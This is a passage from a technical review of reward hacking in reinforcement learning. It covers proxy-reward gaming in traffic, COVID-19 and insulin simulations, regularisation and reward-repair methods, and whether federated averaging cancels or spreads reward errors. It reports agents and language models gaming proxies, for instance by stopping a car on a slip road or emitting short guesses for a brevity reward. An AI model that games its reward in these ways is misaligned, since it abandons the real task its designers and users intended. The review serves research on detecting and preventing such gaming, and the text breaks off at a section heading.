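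where $G$ is the total reward of a trip. Suppose arriving earns 100, staying parked 0 and crashing −10. This reward ranks the three outcomes correctly, but $p$ is only 1/11, so it favours driving even if the car crashes on nine trips out of ten. None of the nine published rewards demanded safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. The strictest would accept about 2,000 times as many crashes. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.)

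These are flaws in the rewards, not observed cases of gaming. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving literature, perhaps because designers had already removed them. All eight teams that described their process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. This tuning may stop working if the final agent trains longer than the agents used to tune the reward.

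### Nine proxies in four environments

Pan and colleagues tested whether more capable agents game their rewards more. They trained agents on nine proxy rewards and measured the true reward separately. The environments cover highway traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. In the main experiment, they varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

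| Environment | Proxy | Kind | Did the true reward fall? | Abrupt change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Underpenalises acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Underpenalises lane changes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Mean speed replaces commuting time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Underpenalises harm to health | Misweighting | No | No |
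| COVID-19 | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces financial cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those it dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size. It fell for only one of the four misweighted proxies and for four of the other five, but nine cases are too few to show that misweighting is safer.

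The clearest abrupt change occurred when the reward used mean speed as a proxy for short commutes. Smaller networks let a self-driving car merge from a slip road, which briefly slowed the traffic. Larger networks kept the car stopped on the slip road. Suppose 19 cars travel at 20 metres per second and would have to slow to 18 to let one more car in. Merging gives a mean speed of 18, while keeping the car stopped gives 19, even though its passengers never arrive.

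In the COVID-19 simulation, agents with larger networks imposed restrictions before many people were visibly ill. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but it was highly damaging politically, which the proxy reward did not measure.

Pan and colleagues also varied three other aspects of capability, each in one environment:

- **Training time:** in Riverraid, the true reward rose at first and then fell as training continued. This happened with the proxy that underweights smooth movement, which had caused no fall when only network size varied.
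- **Action resolution:** in traffic, finer control of acceleration left the proxy reward roughly constant and lowered the true reward.
- **Observation noise:** in the COVID-19 simulation, more testing gave the agent better information. The proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell slightly.

Only the Riverraid result shows the usual pattern of a rising proxy and a falling true reward. In the other two tests, the true reward fell without any clear gain on the proxy.

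Greater capability can also help. In Riverraid with a penalty for shooting, larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points, although some agents exploited a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level.

Agents gamed the proxy reward even when it correlated positively with the true reward. Pan and colleagues ran each trained agent 30 times and measured the correlation between the two rewards across runs. The correlation was lower than early in training but still high in most cases, and it was negative in only one of the four environments they tested.

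They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector they report had at least one task where it ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### What later work confirmed and changed

Laidlaw and colleagues reused the traffic, COVID-19 and insulin simulations, and agents that optimised the proxy without safeguards again earned far less true reward than the base policy. Their main experiments confirm that agents game the proxy in these environments, but do not vary network size and so do not test whether larger networks game it more.

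In the insulin simulation, Pan and colleagues took the true reward to be the treatment's financial cost, from the viewpoint of a poorer patient, and the proxy to be health. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than the hospital visits it avoided. At the paper's prices of $1,350 per visit and $0.32 per unit of insulin, one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 units. Laidlaw and colleagues swapped the two rewards, so the larger networks' lower risk would count as an improvement. Whether this result, one of the five failures Pan and colleagues report, is a failure therefore depends on whose interests the true reward represents.

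In the later work, Laidlaw and colleagues also treat correlation differently, measuring it over individual states and actions. They find that it breaks down once the agent leaves the situations the base policy usually visits.

More recent research has concentrated on language models. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey cases in which models raise their scores by giving longer answers or agreeing with the user. They argue that stronger optimisation makes such problems worse, but this is a hypothesis that organises earlier findings, not a replication of Pan and colleagues' experiments.

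### Staying close to a base policy

If a proxy is reliable only in familiar situations, a designer can penalise the agent for leaving them. Laidlaw and colleagues use the occupancy measure $d^\pi(s,a)$, which is the share of its discounted time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. They measure the distance from the base policy $\pi_0$ by the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\left[\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^{\pi_0}(s,a)}-1\right],$$

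and train the agent to maximise

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2},\qquad \lambda=\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward. A higher correlation weakens the penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this objective, suitably rescaled, gives a lower bound on how much the true reward improves over the base policy.

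In the cleaning example, we use the base policy that cleans each room with probability 0.9. We calculated these values ourselves from the published formula.

| New policy | $\chi^2$ | Change in true reward | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic and bedroom always, kitchen never | 11.35 | −0.7 | −0.938 |
| All three rooms always | 0.37 | +0.3 | +0.076 |
| Attic and bedroom always, kitchen 90% of the time | 0.23 | +0.2 | +0.122 |

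All three policies have the same proxy score, but the penalty strongly disfavours the one that skips the kitchen. The last policy is the best under the penalised objective. It usually cleans the kitchen, as the base policy does, but the agent cannot learn that cleaning it every time would be better. The method therefore needs a base policy that already behaves reasonably in the respects the proxy ignores.

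The penalty on occupancy differs in two ways from the more usual Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty on action probabilities, which FedKL also uses. First, it can be large even when each action changes only slightly, because small changes can add up to a very different outcome. In the insulin simulation, a policy that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy led to blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Second, it uses the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster than KL as behaviour becomes more unusual. If an agent visits a situation 100 times as often as the base policy does, that situation contributes about 4.6 per visit to the KL divergence but 99 to chi-squared.

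Occupancy is hard to calculate directly in large environments, so Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, ORPO, trains a second network to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the base policy's. ORPO uses this network's output to estimate the ratio in the formula and subtracts a penalty from each reward.

They tested ORPO in the three simulations, in a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes, and on a language model. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, with the traffic and insulin values in thousands.

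| Training | Traffic | COVID-19 | Insulin | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The chi-squared penalty closed about 85% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only 11% in the COVID-19 simulation. For the language model, where penalties on actions and on occupancy are equivalent, chi-squared scored 16.94 and KL 16.81, compared with 9.16 without a penalty.

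These results are somewhat optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A designer who could measure the true reward that well might not need the proxy. The formula for $\lambda$ does not fully solve this, since it depends on an unknown correlation.

A high correlation can also be misleading. Suppose a heating controller's base policy varies the night-time temperature between 20 and 22 °C. Nobody is cold at those temperatures, so a reward that ignores night-time discomfort agrees perfectly with the true reward, giving $r = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$. The formula then applies no penalty when the agent turns the heating off. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the new policy visits only states and actions that the base policy also visits, so an implementation has to enforce that condition separately.

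### Training against every sufficiently correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) extend this approach in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They consider every reward function that has correlation $r$ with the proxy under the base policy, and train the agent to maximise its return under the worst of them.

To compare these functions, they rescale each one to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. Any function in the set is then $r$ times the rescaled proxy, plus an unknown part that is uncorrelated with the proxy. If $z$ is the new policy's average rescaled proxy reward, its worst-case return is

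$$r\,z-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-z^2}.$$

The first term is what the policy earns from the proxy part, and the second is the most it can lose on the unknown part. Subtracting $z^2$ removes the change in behaviour that the proxy accounts for, which makes the guarantee tighter than Laidlaw and colleagues' bound. For the best policy in the cleaning example, the guaranteed improvement rises from 0.122 to 0.167, while the actual improvement is 0.2.

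Liu and colleagues tested their method, Max-Min, in the same five settings. It had better worst-case returns than ORPO and remained competitive on the true reward. This is partly expected, since Max-Min optimises the worst case directly. In a broader test, they sampled 1,000 possible reward functions at each of several correlations in the traffic and COVID-19 simulations. Max-Min had the highest average return and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations.

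In the experiments, ORPO's second network was trained too little to recognise some unfamiliar situations, so the agent still visited them. Training that network for longer greatly reduced the problem.

The method still needs a base policy and a value for $r$. Liu and colleagues searched for the $r$ with the best worst-case return, which gave values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. These values worked well in simulation, but they are not estimates of how good the proxies are. The guarantee also does not cover states and actions that the base policy never visits, where the worst-case reward has no lower limit. When evaluating worst-case returns, the researchers excluded trajectories that reached these states and actions and reported separately how often this happened.

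A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. This assumption excludes implausible rewards and makes it possible to see which features a policy is most vulnerable to. However, this version performed worse when the true reward included features that were missing during training. A designer who forgot to account for sleeping people in a heating system's reward would probably leave them out of the features too.

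### Repairing the reward with human judgments

People's judgments can supply information about the true reward that the proxy lacks. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the hand-written reward and learn a correction $g$ for each transition:

$$\hat r(s,a,s')=r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s')+g(s,a,s').$$

Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), repeats these steps:

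1. An agent trains on the current reward $\hat r$.
2. A person compares trajectories from this agent with trajectories from a reference policy, and says which of each pair is better.
3. A network learns a new correction that makes $\hat r$ agree with all the judgments so far.

Many corrections to the reward could fit the same judgments. If the person prefers a warm night to a cold one, PBRR could raise the reward for the warm night or lower it for the cold one. It favours lowering the reward, because agents usually game a proxy through behaviour that it scores too highly. It also tries to leave the reward unchanged wherever the original proxy already ranked a pair correctly. Both tendencies weaken over time, so later judgments can override them.

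Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR in the traffic, COVID-19, insulin and tomato environments, running each three times. It outperformed the reference policy in all four. After two corrections, it beat every alternative except in traffic, where it matched a method that learns the whole reward from preferences. It matched or beat the chi-squared approach, but weak reference policies limited that approach's results. PBRR still worked well with a randomly initialised reference policy, which only has to provide a useful contrast.

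The main burden is collecting the preference judgments, but in these experiments a program generated them from the true reward, with some random errors. People may make more systematic mistakes, especially when comparing long trajectories. In the insulin simulation, one trajectory lasts 5,760 steps, or 20 days at one decision every five minutes.

A repaired reward can also fail under further optimisation. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained agents on the repaired rewards for longer, performance held steady or improved in the traffic and COVID-19 simulations but eventually deteriorated in the insulin simulation. The repaired insulin reward was still a proxy, and a designer would have to keep collecting judgments as training continued.

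## Whether averaging protects against gamed rewards

Repairing a single reward takes human judgments or a trusted base policy. A federation might get some of the same benefit without either, because it averages many clients. If their rewards contain different mistakes, averaging could cancel the mistakes and keep the task the rewards have in common. This can work, but only under conditions that many federations do not meet.

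### The argument for protection

Suppose that all clients have the same true reward $r^*$. Each client's proxy reward is then the true reward plus two errors:

$$r_c(s,a)=r^*(s,a)+b(s,a)+e_c(s,a).$$

All clients share the error $b$, while the error $e_c$ is specific to client $c$. A motion sensor that misses sleeping people contributes to $b$ if every house has one, and to $e_c$ if only house $c$ does.

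The argument that averaging protects against gaming has four premises:

- The client-specific errors are independent of each other.
- They are centred on zero, so overpayments and underpayments balance across clients.
- The clients have the same dynamics and starting states.
- The server averages often enough to keep client drift negligible.

With common dynamics and frequent averaging, the federation optimises the clients' mean reward,

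$$\bar r=r^*+b+\frac1M\sum_c e_c.$$

If the client-specific errors are also independent and centred on zero, their mean shrinks as clients join. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) gives the matching formula for a panel of automated judges that score a language model's answers. In the notation used here, the variance of the mean error is $\mathrm{Var}(b)+\mathrm{Var}(e_c)/M$. If both errors have a standard deviation of 1, the total error has a standard deviation of 1.41 with one client, 1.05 with ten and 1.005 with a hundred, by which point nearly all of the remaining error is shared.

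Afrin and Shihab also prove that the shared error cannot be identified from the judges' scores alone, because adding a function to the true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Similarly, ten rewards with no penalty for a cold bedroom could mean that all ten bedrooms are empty or that all ten sensors are faulty.

### An exploit among ten clients

In a hypothetical example, ten clients repeatedly choose between a task and an exploit. The task has a true value of 1, and every client's reward gives it 1. An exploit has a true value of 0, but a client's reward gives it $K$ if the reward contains that exploit and 0 otherwise. With $K=5$, any client that trains alone on a reward containing an exploit learns to use it.

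If each of the ten clients has a different exploit, every exploit has a mean reward of 0.5, so the best common policy does the task, even though each agent would have gamed its reward if trained alone. If three clients share one exploit, its mean reward is 1.5 and the best common policy uses it. Even if nine clients have sound rewards, an exploit with $K=50$ on the tenth has a mean reward of 5, so all ten receive a policy that earns no true reward.

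In general, an exploit that $m$ of $M$ clients share outweighs the task when $mK > M$. The size of an error therefore matters as much as the number of clients that make it. With one faulty client and $K=50$, the task outweighs the exploit only if the federation has more than 50 clients.

Exploits can also coincide by chance. Suppose each client's reward contains any given exploit with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, and $K$ is 5. With ten clients, an exploit needs at least three of them to win, and a given exploit has a 7% chance of reaching that number. If the environment offers ten possible exploits, the chance that at least one wins is 52%. With 100 clients, an exploit needs more than 20 of them, and the chance that at least one of the ten wins falls to 0.8%. But if the environment offers 1,000 exploits, the chance rises to 55%. Adding clients therefore helps, but an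 environment with more possible exploits needs more clients.

The agent must also be able to learn the task before it settles on an exploit. If it succeeds at the task only 20% of the time early in training, attempting the task earns an average of 0.2, less than the 0.5 for each exploit. Gradient training may therefore settle on an exploit, even if the agent could eventually learn to do the task reliably and the best common policy would be to do it.

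### Clients rarely make independent mistakes

The assumption that clients' reward errors are independent fails when every client uses the same reward. The eight robots that Tun and colleagues trained differ only in their environments, so they all share any error in the reward, and averaging cannot remove it.

Rewards copied from one template are only slightly better. A heating manufacturer might let each household set its own comfort limits but supply the rest of the formula. The households' mistakes about their limits could then cancel, but any mistake the manufacturer made about occupancy would remain in every reward. *Federated Agent Optimization*, a 2026 survey, describes a method in which a language model at the coordinator could propose a reward function and each client would score it against its own private outcomes. This could spread one error even more directly. The scoring could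 catch some mistakes, but only if the clients' outcomes already show them.

Rewards that different people write independently may still have similar errors. Nobody seems to have measured this for hand-written rewards, but there are measurements for language models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) concerns Fermi estimation, in which models make rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591. With a correlation of $\rho$, $M$ estimates are worth only

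$$M_{\text{eff}}=\frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Thirty models were therefore worth about 1.65, and even an unlimited number would be worth less than 1.7. Engineers who learn from the same textbooks and adapt the same published rewards could have correlated errors too, though how strongly is unknown.

Some shared errors are harmless because they do not change which policy is best. *Wrong Together* (2026) reports that 58% of the error variance of language models that simulate users is common to all of them. About two thirds of this shared part was constant across countries, so it cancelled in comparisons between countries. The remaining shared part made up 21% of the original variance. Similarly, a reward error that adds the same amount to every policy's return cancels when an agent compares policies, as with potential-based shaping. Only shared error that differs between policies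 can lead to gaming.

### Agents look for overpayments

Errors can be centred on zero across all behaviours and still mislead an agent, because the agent does not choose behaviour at random. It looks for the highest reward and so tends to find the overpayments. Afrin and Shihab analyse the simplest kind of search, in which a model generates $N$ answers and keeps the one that the judges score highest. The score of that answer exceeds its true quality by at most about

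$$\sqrt{2v\log N},$$

on average, where $v$ limits the variance of the mean error. (The formula leaves out any constant error that affects all answers to the same question.) Searching 1,024 answers instead of 32 raises this bound by 41%. With independent errors, doubling the number of judges would cancel that increase, since $v$ would fall by half.

This is fairly reassuring, but the bound assumes that very large errors are extremely rare, which rules out cases like the client with $K=50$. Afrin and Shihab also say that their result does not cover policy training in which the errors stop being well calibrated as the policy changes.

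Errors in hand-written rewards often skew upward. A designer who forgets a penalty, such as one for discomfort at night, can only make the reward too high. If several designers forget the same penalty, their errors have a positive mean, which acts like a shared error even if they worked independently. Suppose 30% of clients' rewards contain an exploit with $K=5$. As the federation grows, the exploit's mean reward approaches 1.5, so adding clients makes the wrong policy more certain. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) likewise shows algebraically that averaging estimates from language models leaves their common bias unchanged, however many estimates are averaged.

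Testing may not reveal these excess rewards because, as Liu and colleagues note, a proxy that looks accurate under a base policy can still be wrong elsewhere. Designers mostly correct the mistakes they see, so the remaining ones probably involve unusual behaviour, where several designers could have missed the same error.

### Exploits that only one client can reach

Averaging rewards dilutes an exploit only if the other clients visit the same state and would earn less there by using the exploit. These conditions may not hold when the clients' dynamics differ.

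Suppose one robot's building has a storeroom that the other nine buildings lack, and in it that robot's reward is 1 for doing the task and 5 for using an exploit. The other robots never enter a storeroom, so only the first robot's reward affects what the common policy does there. The exploit adds $5/10=0.5$ to the average objective and the task adds $1/10=0.1$, so the common policy uses the exploit, whatever the size of the federation. If all ten robots could enter the storeroom and the other nine had sound rewards, the exploit would average 0.5 and the task 1, so the policy would do the task.

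If the agents used a small table with a separate entry for each state, the damage would be limited to the storeroom. A neural network might carry the behaviour over to similar rooms in other buildings, or lose it because most of its training data come from elsewhere.

Different dynamics can also help. Suppose all ten robots have the same faulty reward, but the exploit needs a gap between two obstacles, and only one building has that gap. If the robots cannot tell from their sensors whether the gap is there, trying the exploit wastes time in the other nine buildings. The average objective then penalises it even though all ten robots share the error.

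### Local training can undo the protection

In the earlier example of ten clients that each have a different exploit, averaging with $K=5$ often gives them a policy that does the task and earns a true reward of 1. If the clients instead train to completion before the server averages their action probabilities, each learns to use only its own exploit. The averaged policy then uses each exploit 10% of the time and never does the task, so it earns a true reward of 0.

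This is another illustration, but it can also show how often the server has to average. Suppose each client takes natural policy gradient steps that multiply an action's probability by $e^{0.1r}$ before rescaling. After $H$ local steps, and before rescaling, a client has multiplied the task's probability by $e^{0.1H}$ and its own exploit's by $e^{0.5H}$. The other nine exploits pay it nothing, so their probabilities have not changed. If all ten exploits start out equally likely, averaging raises the task's probability only when

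$$10\,e^{0.1H}>e^{0.5H}+9.$$

With three local steps, the left side is 13.50 and the right side is 13.48, so the federation learns the task very slowly and the true reward eventually rises to 1. With four, the left side is 14.9 and the right side is 16.4, so the task's probability falls every round until the policy consists entirely of exploits and the true reward is 0.

Unlike a shared error, this failure also lowers the proxy return. A client that plays only its own exploit earns 5 under its own reward, but the averaged policy earns it 0.5, less than the 1 it would earn by doing the task. Clients that measured the proxy return after averaging would therefore notice a problem.

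The result also depends on what the server averages. If it averages the logarithms of the probabilities, as FedNPG does, $H$ local steps multiply the task's weight by $e^{0.1H}$ and each exploit's by only $e^{0.05H}$, so the policy comes to favor the task over each exploit for any finite number of local steps. Averaging the clients' Q-values also works, since the task has a mean value of 1 and each exploit has 0.5. Both methods preserve the size of the reward each client gives an action.

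Preserving these sizes is a disadvantage when one client has a very large error. The table compares the true reward of the averaged policy in three federations of ten clients each.

| Clients' rewards | Averaging Q-values | Averaging action probabilities after full local training |
|---|---|---|
| Ten different exploits, $K=5$ | 1 | 0 |
| Seven sound, three with the same exploit, $K=5$ | 0 | 0.7 |
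| Nine sound, one with an exploit, $K=50$ | 0 | 0.9 |

Averaging the probabilities of fully trained policies gives each client an equal vote. Voting works better when a few clients have large errors, while averaging values works better when most clients have different errors. But voting may work less well in tasks with many steps than the table suggests. If all ten steps of a task must be right, a policy that is right 90% of the time at each step succeeds in only about 35% of episodes.

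### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have given federated clients hand-written rewards that they can game and then measured the true return. The closest federated work may be *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2023), in which an attacker corrupts the rewards of some clients. The paper's defence gives each client credit according to how well its policy performs. In that setting, the attacker wants training to fail and the other clients' rewards are sound, whereas reward gaming needs no attacker and can affect every client at once.

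Researchers could run the missing experiment in the traffic simulation from Pan and colleagues, which already has several proxy rewards and a separate true reward. They could vary how many clients share a proxy and how many local steps clients take, then compare the results with those of clients that train alone. For now, the nearest evidence comes from language models, where researchers have averaged rewards in several ways.

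### Averaged reward models and averaged labels

A reward model is a network that learns to score a language model's answers, usually from human preferences. Like a hand-written reward, it can be gamed. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to measure this, using a larger "gold" reward model in place of the true reward.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) tested whether combining the scores of several reward models reduces gaming. Ensembles did better than single models, and they generalised better when their members were pretrained separately than when the members differed only in the last stage of training. Some gaming remained because all the members made similar errors. If the same holds for hand-written rewards, clients that write their rewards separately would benefit more from averaging than clients that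 each adjust a common template.

In 2024, Ramé and colleagues averaged the weights of several reward models, which is closer to what a federated server does. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) says that this also reduces gaming without eliminating it, because the models share systematic errors. But for this claim it cites Eisenstein and colleagues, who combined the models' outputs rather than their weights.

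More recent measurements suggest that averaging improves the accuracy of the scores more than the choice of answers. Afrin and Shihab had a small language model write up to 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems, and five judges picked the best. The chosen answer's score overstated its quality by 0.107 less with the full panel than with single judges, but the share of correct choices rose by only 2.8 percentage points. In a separate test, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The gain in correct choices may have been small partly because the model had written a correct answer to only 41% of the problems.

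Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, tested the difference between shared and specific errors more directly, though with a single learner. Each training step added up gradients from many maths problems, so a mislabelled problem acted much like a client with a wrong reward. They flipped some labels and measured whether the combined gradient still pointed in the same direction as with correct labels.

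Flipping up to 30% of the labels at random did not change the direction, after a correction for sampling noise. Flipping the same share by a common rule, which targeted the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, destroyed it. Wilson and colleagues prove that random flips with probability $\varepsilon$ only shrink the expected gradient, to $1-2\varepsilon$ times its original size. At 30%, steps would be 40% as large, so training would be slower but would still move in the right direction.

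Wilson and colleagues also trained on labels that the model chose by majority vote among its own answers. On 76 problems where the majority was wrong, the combined update still raised the expected true reward for 82% of them, because the other problems outweighed the wrong label. They expect this effect to fail if training returns to the same problems until their errors accumulate. Averaging might similarly protect a client with a faulty reward, but taking many local steps on that reward resembles returning to the same problems.

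These studies combine rewards or gradients before the model changes, whereas in federated averaging the server combines policies that have already trained on different rewards. The two methods are equivalent only when clients have the same dynamics and the server averages often, so the studies provide little evidence about federations with long local training.

### When combining rewards causes gaming

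Averaging can also create a problem that none of the separate rewards has. Li and colleagues trained language models on maths problems with two reasonable rewards, one for a correct answer and one for an answer shorter than 200 tokens (word fragments). They measured pass@4, the share of new problems for which at least one of four attempts was correct. The table shows their results for Qwen3-4B, which has four billion parameters.

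| Training reward | pass@4 | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.076 | 497 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 |
| Correctness and brevity, equal weights | 0.220 | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if the answer is correct | 0.581 | 175 |

With equal weights, the model stopped solving the problems and guessed an answer in nine tokens. The guess always earned the brevity reward and was sometimes correct. Li and colleagues also tried a second, outright flawed reward, which rewarded negative answers although only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. With equal weights, the model gave negative answers almost every time, and its pass@4 fell to 0.041, below the original model's.

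Li and colleagues explain this with a simple model of two actions. One always earns the easy reward, and the other earns the hard reward with probability $\rho$ below 1. If neither action can earn both rewards, the easy action has a mean total of 1 and the hard one a mean total of $\rho$. They prove that GRPO then converges to the easy action from any starting policy, under any rule that treats the two rewards alike. This counts as gaming only if the designer values the hard reward enough that $\rho w_P>w_A$, where $w_P$ and $w_A$ are the weights of the hard and easy rewards in the true reward. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the hard action is better under the true reward whenever it succeeds more than one time in nine.

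The same could happen in a federation if one client rewarded correct answers and another rewarded short ones. If both clients work on the same problems and each takes a single GRPO step before the server averages, their mean update should match, apart from its scale, that of MO-GRPO, which normalises each reward separately before adding them. In Li and colleagues' test with the brevity reward, MO-GRPO had a pass@4 of 0.217. Frequent averaging would probably not have prevented this failure, although nobody has run the federated version.

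Giving the second reward less weight helped only sometimes. With 90% of the weight on correctness, the reward for negative answers had little effect on Qwen3-4B, which reached a pass@4 of 0.616, but a smaller model's pass@4 fell to 0.040. GRPO's normalisation is part of the reason. If none of the answers to a hard problem is correct, the rewards are all 0 or 0.1, and dividing by their standard deviation makes that difference count as much as one between 0 and 1.

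A related problem could affect a federation with nine sound clients and one faulty one. GRPO produces no update when every answer to a problem gets the same reward. The sound clients would therefore contribute nothing on problems they cannot yet solve. Averaging would shrink the faulty client's update to a tenth of its size, but that client alone would still set the direction of the averaged update. This is an inference from how GRPO works, not an experimental result.

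In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave equal weight to accuracy, correct formatting and length control, each scored from 0 to 1. Between training steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, so the combined formatting and length scores rose from 1.19 to 1.88, out of a maximum of 2. After training, mean accuracy on three sets of maths problems was 37.5%, down from 55.9% before training.

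Combining rewards can cause gaming, but the effect varied with the model and the algorithm. Equal weights raised the accuracy of another model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, from 8.5% to 15.9%. When Yuan and colleagues trained the first model with the older algorithm PPO instead of GRPO, its accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

Changing the weights during training reduced the damage. With the first model, fixed weights reached 37.5% accuracy. Yuan and colleagues' method, which gives more weight to rewards that lag behind, fluctuate or stop improving, reached 60.7%. An earlier method, which favours the rewards that have recently improved most, reached 51.2%. FGRPO and FedDIA similarly favour improving clients, so their weights may not always speed up gaming as they would in the heating example.

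Giving a quantity more weight does not guarantee a better result on that quantity. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reward that gave 60% of its weight to correct syntax led to a syntax score of 0.662, compared with 0.926 under another version of the reward. The paper attributes the low score to policy collapse, in which the model produces only a narrow range of outputs, and not to gaming. Likewise, if a server gave more weight to its most trustworthy clients, the common policy would not necessarily serve them better.

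### Whether pooled data bring gaming sooner

Federated agents may also start gaming a reward sooner than single agents do. This is an inference from two separate findings. *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication* (2026) notes that pooling reduces the samples each client needs in Q-learning, and Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents sometimes game a proxy reward more. If one heating controller would start gaming its reward after a year of experience, fifty houses pooling their experience could reach the same point in about a week.

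Adding clients also makes it more likely that one of them finds a rare exploit. If each client has a 1% chance of finding it in a given week, the chance that at least one of fifty clients finds it that week is 39%. If the exploit comes from an error that all the clients' rewards share, the next averaging step passes part of the learned behavior to every other client, and each client's own reward then reinforces it.

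The speedup may be smaller than this. Fifty clients reduce sampling noise but do not shorten training that is slow for other reasons. If one client briefly discovers the exploit before the other 49 have moved towards it, averaging dilutes that client's change, and the discovery might disappear before it spreads. If the exploit depends on a client-specific error, the other clients' rewards would also discourage it.

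Even if gaming started earlier, the final policy would not necessarily be worse than that of a single agent with the same total experience. The main difference would be that people had less time to notice the gaming. A homeowner might notice a single controller gradually letting the bedroom get colder over a winter, but fifty controllers training together could make the same change within a month.

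## Detecting and limiting gamed rewards in a federation

If fifty controllers start gaming a reward before any homeowner notices, the server may not detect it either. It receives only the clients' updates and, in some schemes, their returns, and both come from the proxy reward.

### Why a gaming client looks successful

In the earlier example, ten clients choose between a task worth 1 and an exploit that a faulty reward scores at 5. Suppose nine clients improve from 0.8 to 1 by learning the task, while the tenth goes from 0.8 to 5 by finding the exploit. If the server weights clients by improvement, as FedDIA does, the tenth client gets 23% of the weight instead of 10%.

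The server cannot treat every high return as suspect either, because a client may have an easy environment or may have learned the task first. But a high return can also be misleading. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment with combined rewards, the total reward rose sharply just as accuracy collapsed, so judging by the total alone would have made this look like the best part of training.

Privacy protection can leave the server with even less information. With secure aggregation, clients add random numbers to their updates that cancel in the sum, so the server learns the total but no single update. *Federated Agent Optimization* points out that this makes it harder to validate what clients share. Most defences compare clients, which a server cannot do if it sees only the total.

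### Medians, trimmed means and filters

Robust aggregation replaces the server's average with a rule that limits the influence of unusual updates. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Wang and Gong, 2025) describes several such rules. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter separately. The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. Filters such as FedPG-BR compare whole updates. FedPG-BR computes a median update, keeps the updates that resemble it in direction and length, and averages those.

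The table shows these rules applied to five heating controllers. Each controller uploads a change to one parameter, how many minutes before breakfast reheating starts. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values, and the filter drops updates more than 20 minutes from the median.

| Situation | Updates | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Filter | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward has a unit error | 9, 10, 10, 11, 100 | 28 | 10 | 10.3 | 10 | 10 |
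| One house is very draughty | 9, 10, 10, 11, 100 | 28 | 10 | 10.3 | 10 | 28 |
| Four motion sensors miss sleeping people | −31, −30, −30, −29, 10 | −22 | −30 | −29.7 | −30 | 10 |

The right answer in the second row assumes that comfort in every house falls quadratically, with the same coefficient, as the start time moves away from that house's optimum.

All three robust rules correct the unit error, but they also exclude the draughty house, so it will be cold at breakfast. In the third row, where four sensors are faulty, they do worse than the plain mean because they exclude the only client whose reward is right.

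The server receives the same five numbers in the first two rows, so no rule that uses only those numbers can tell the rows apart. The right answers are 18 minutes apart, so any such rule is wrong by at least 9 minutes in one of the rows.

### What the guarantees assume

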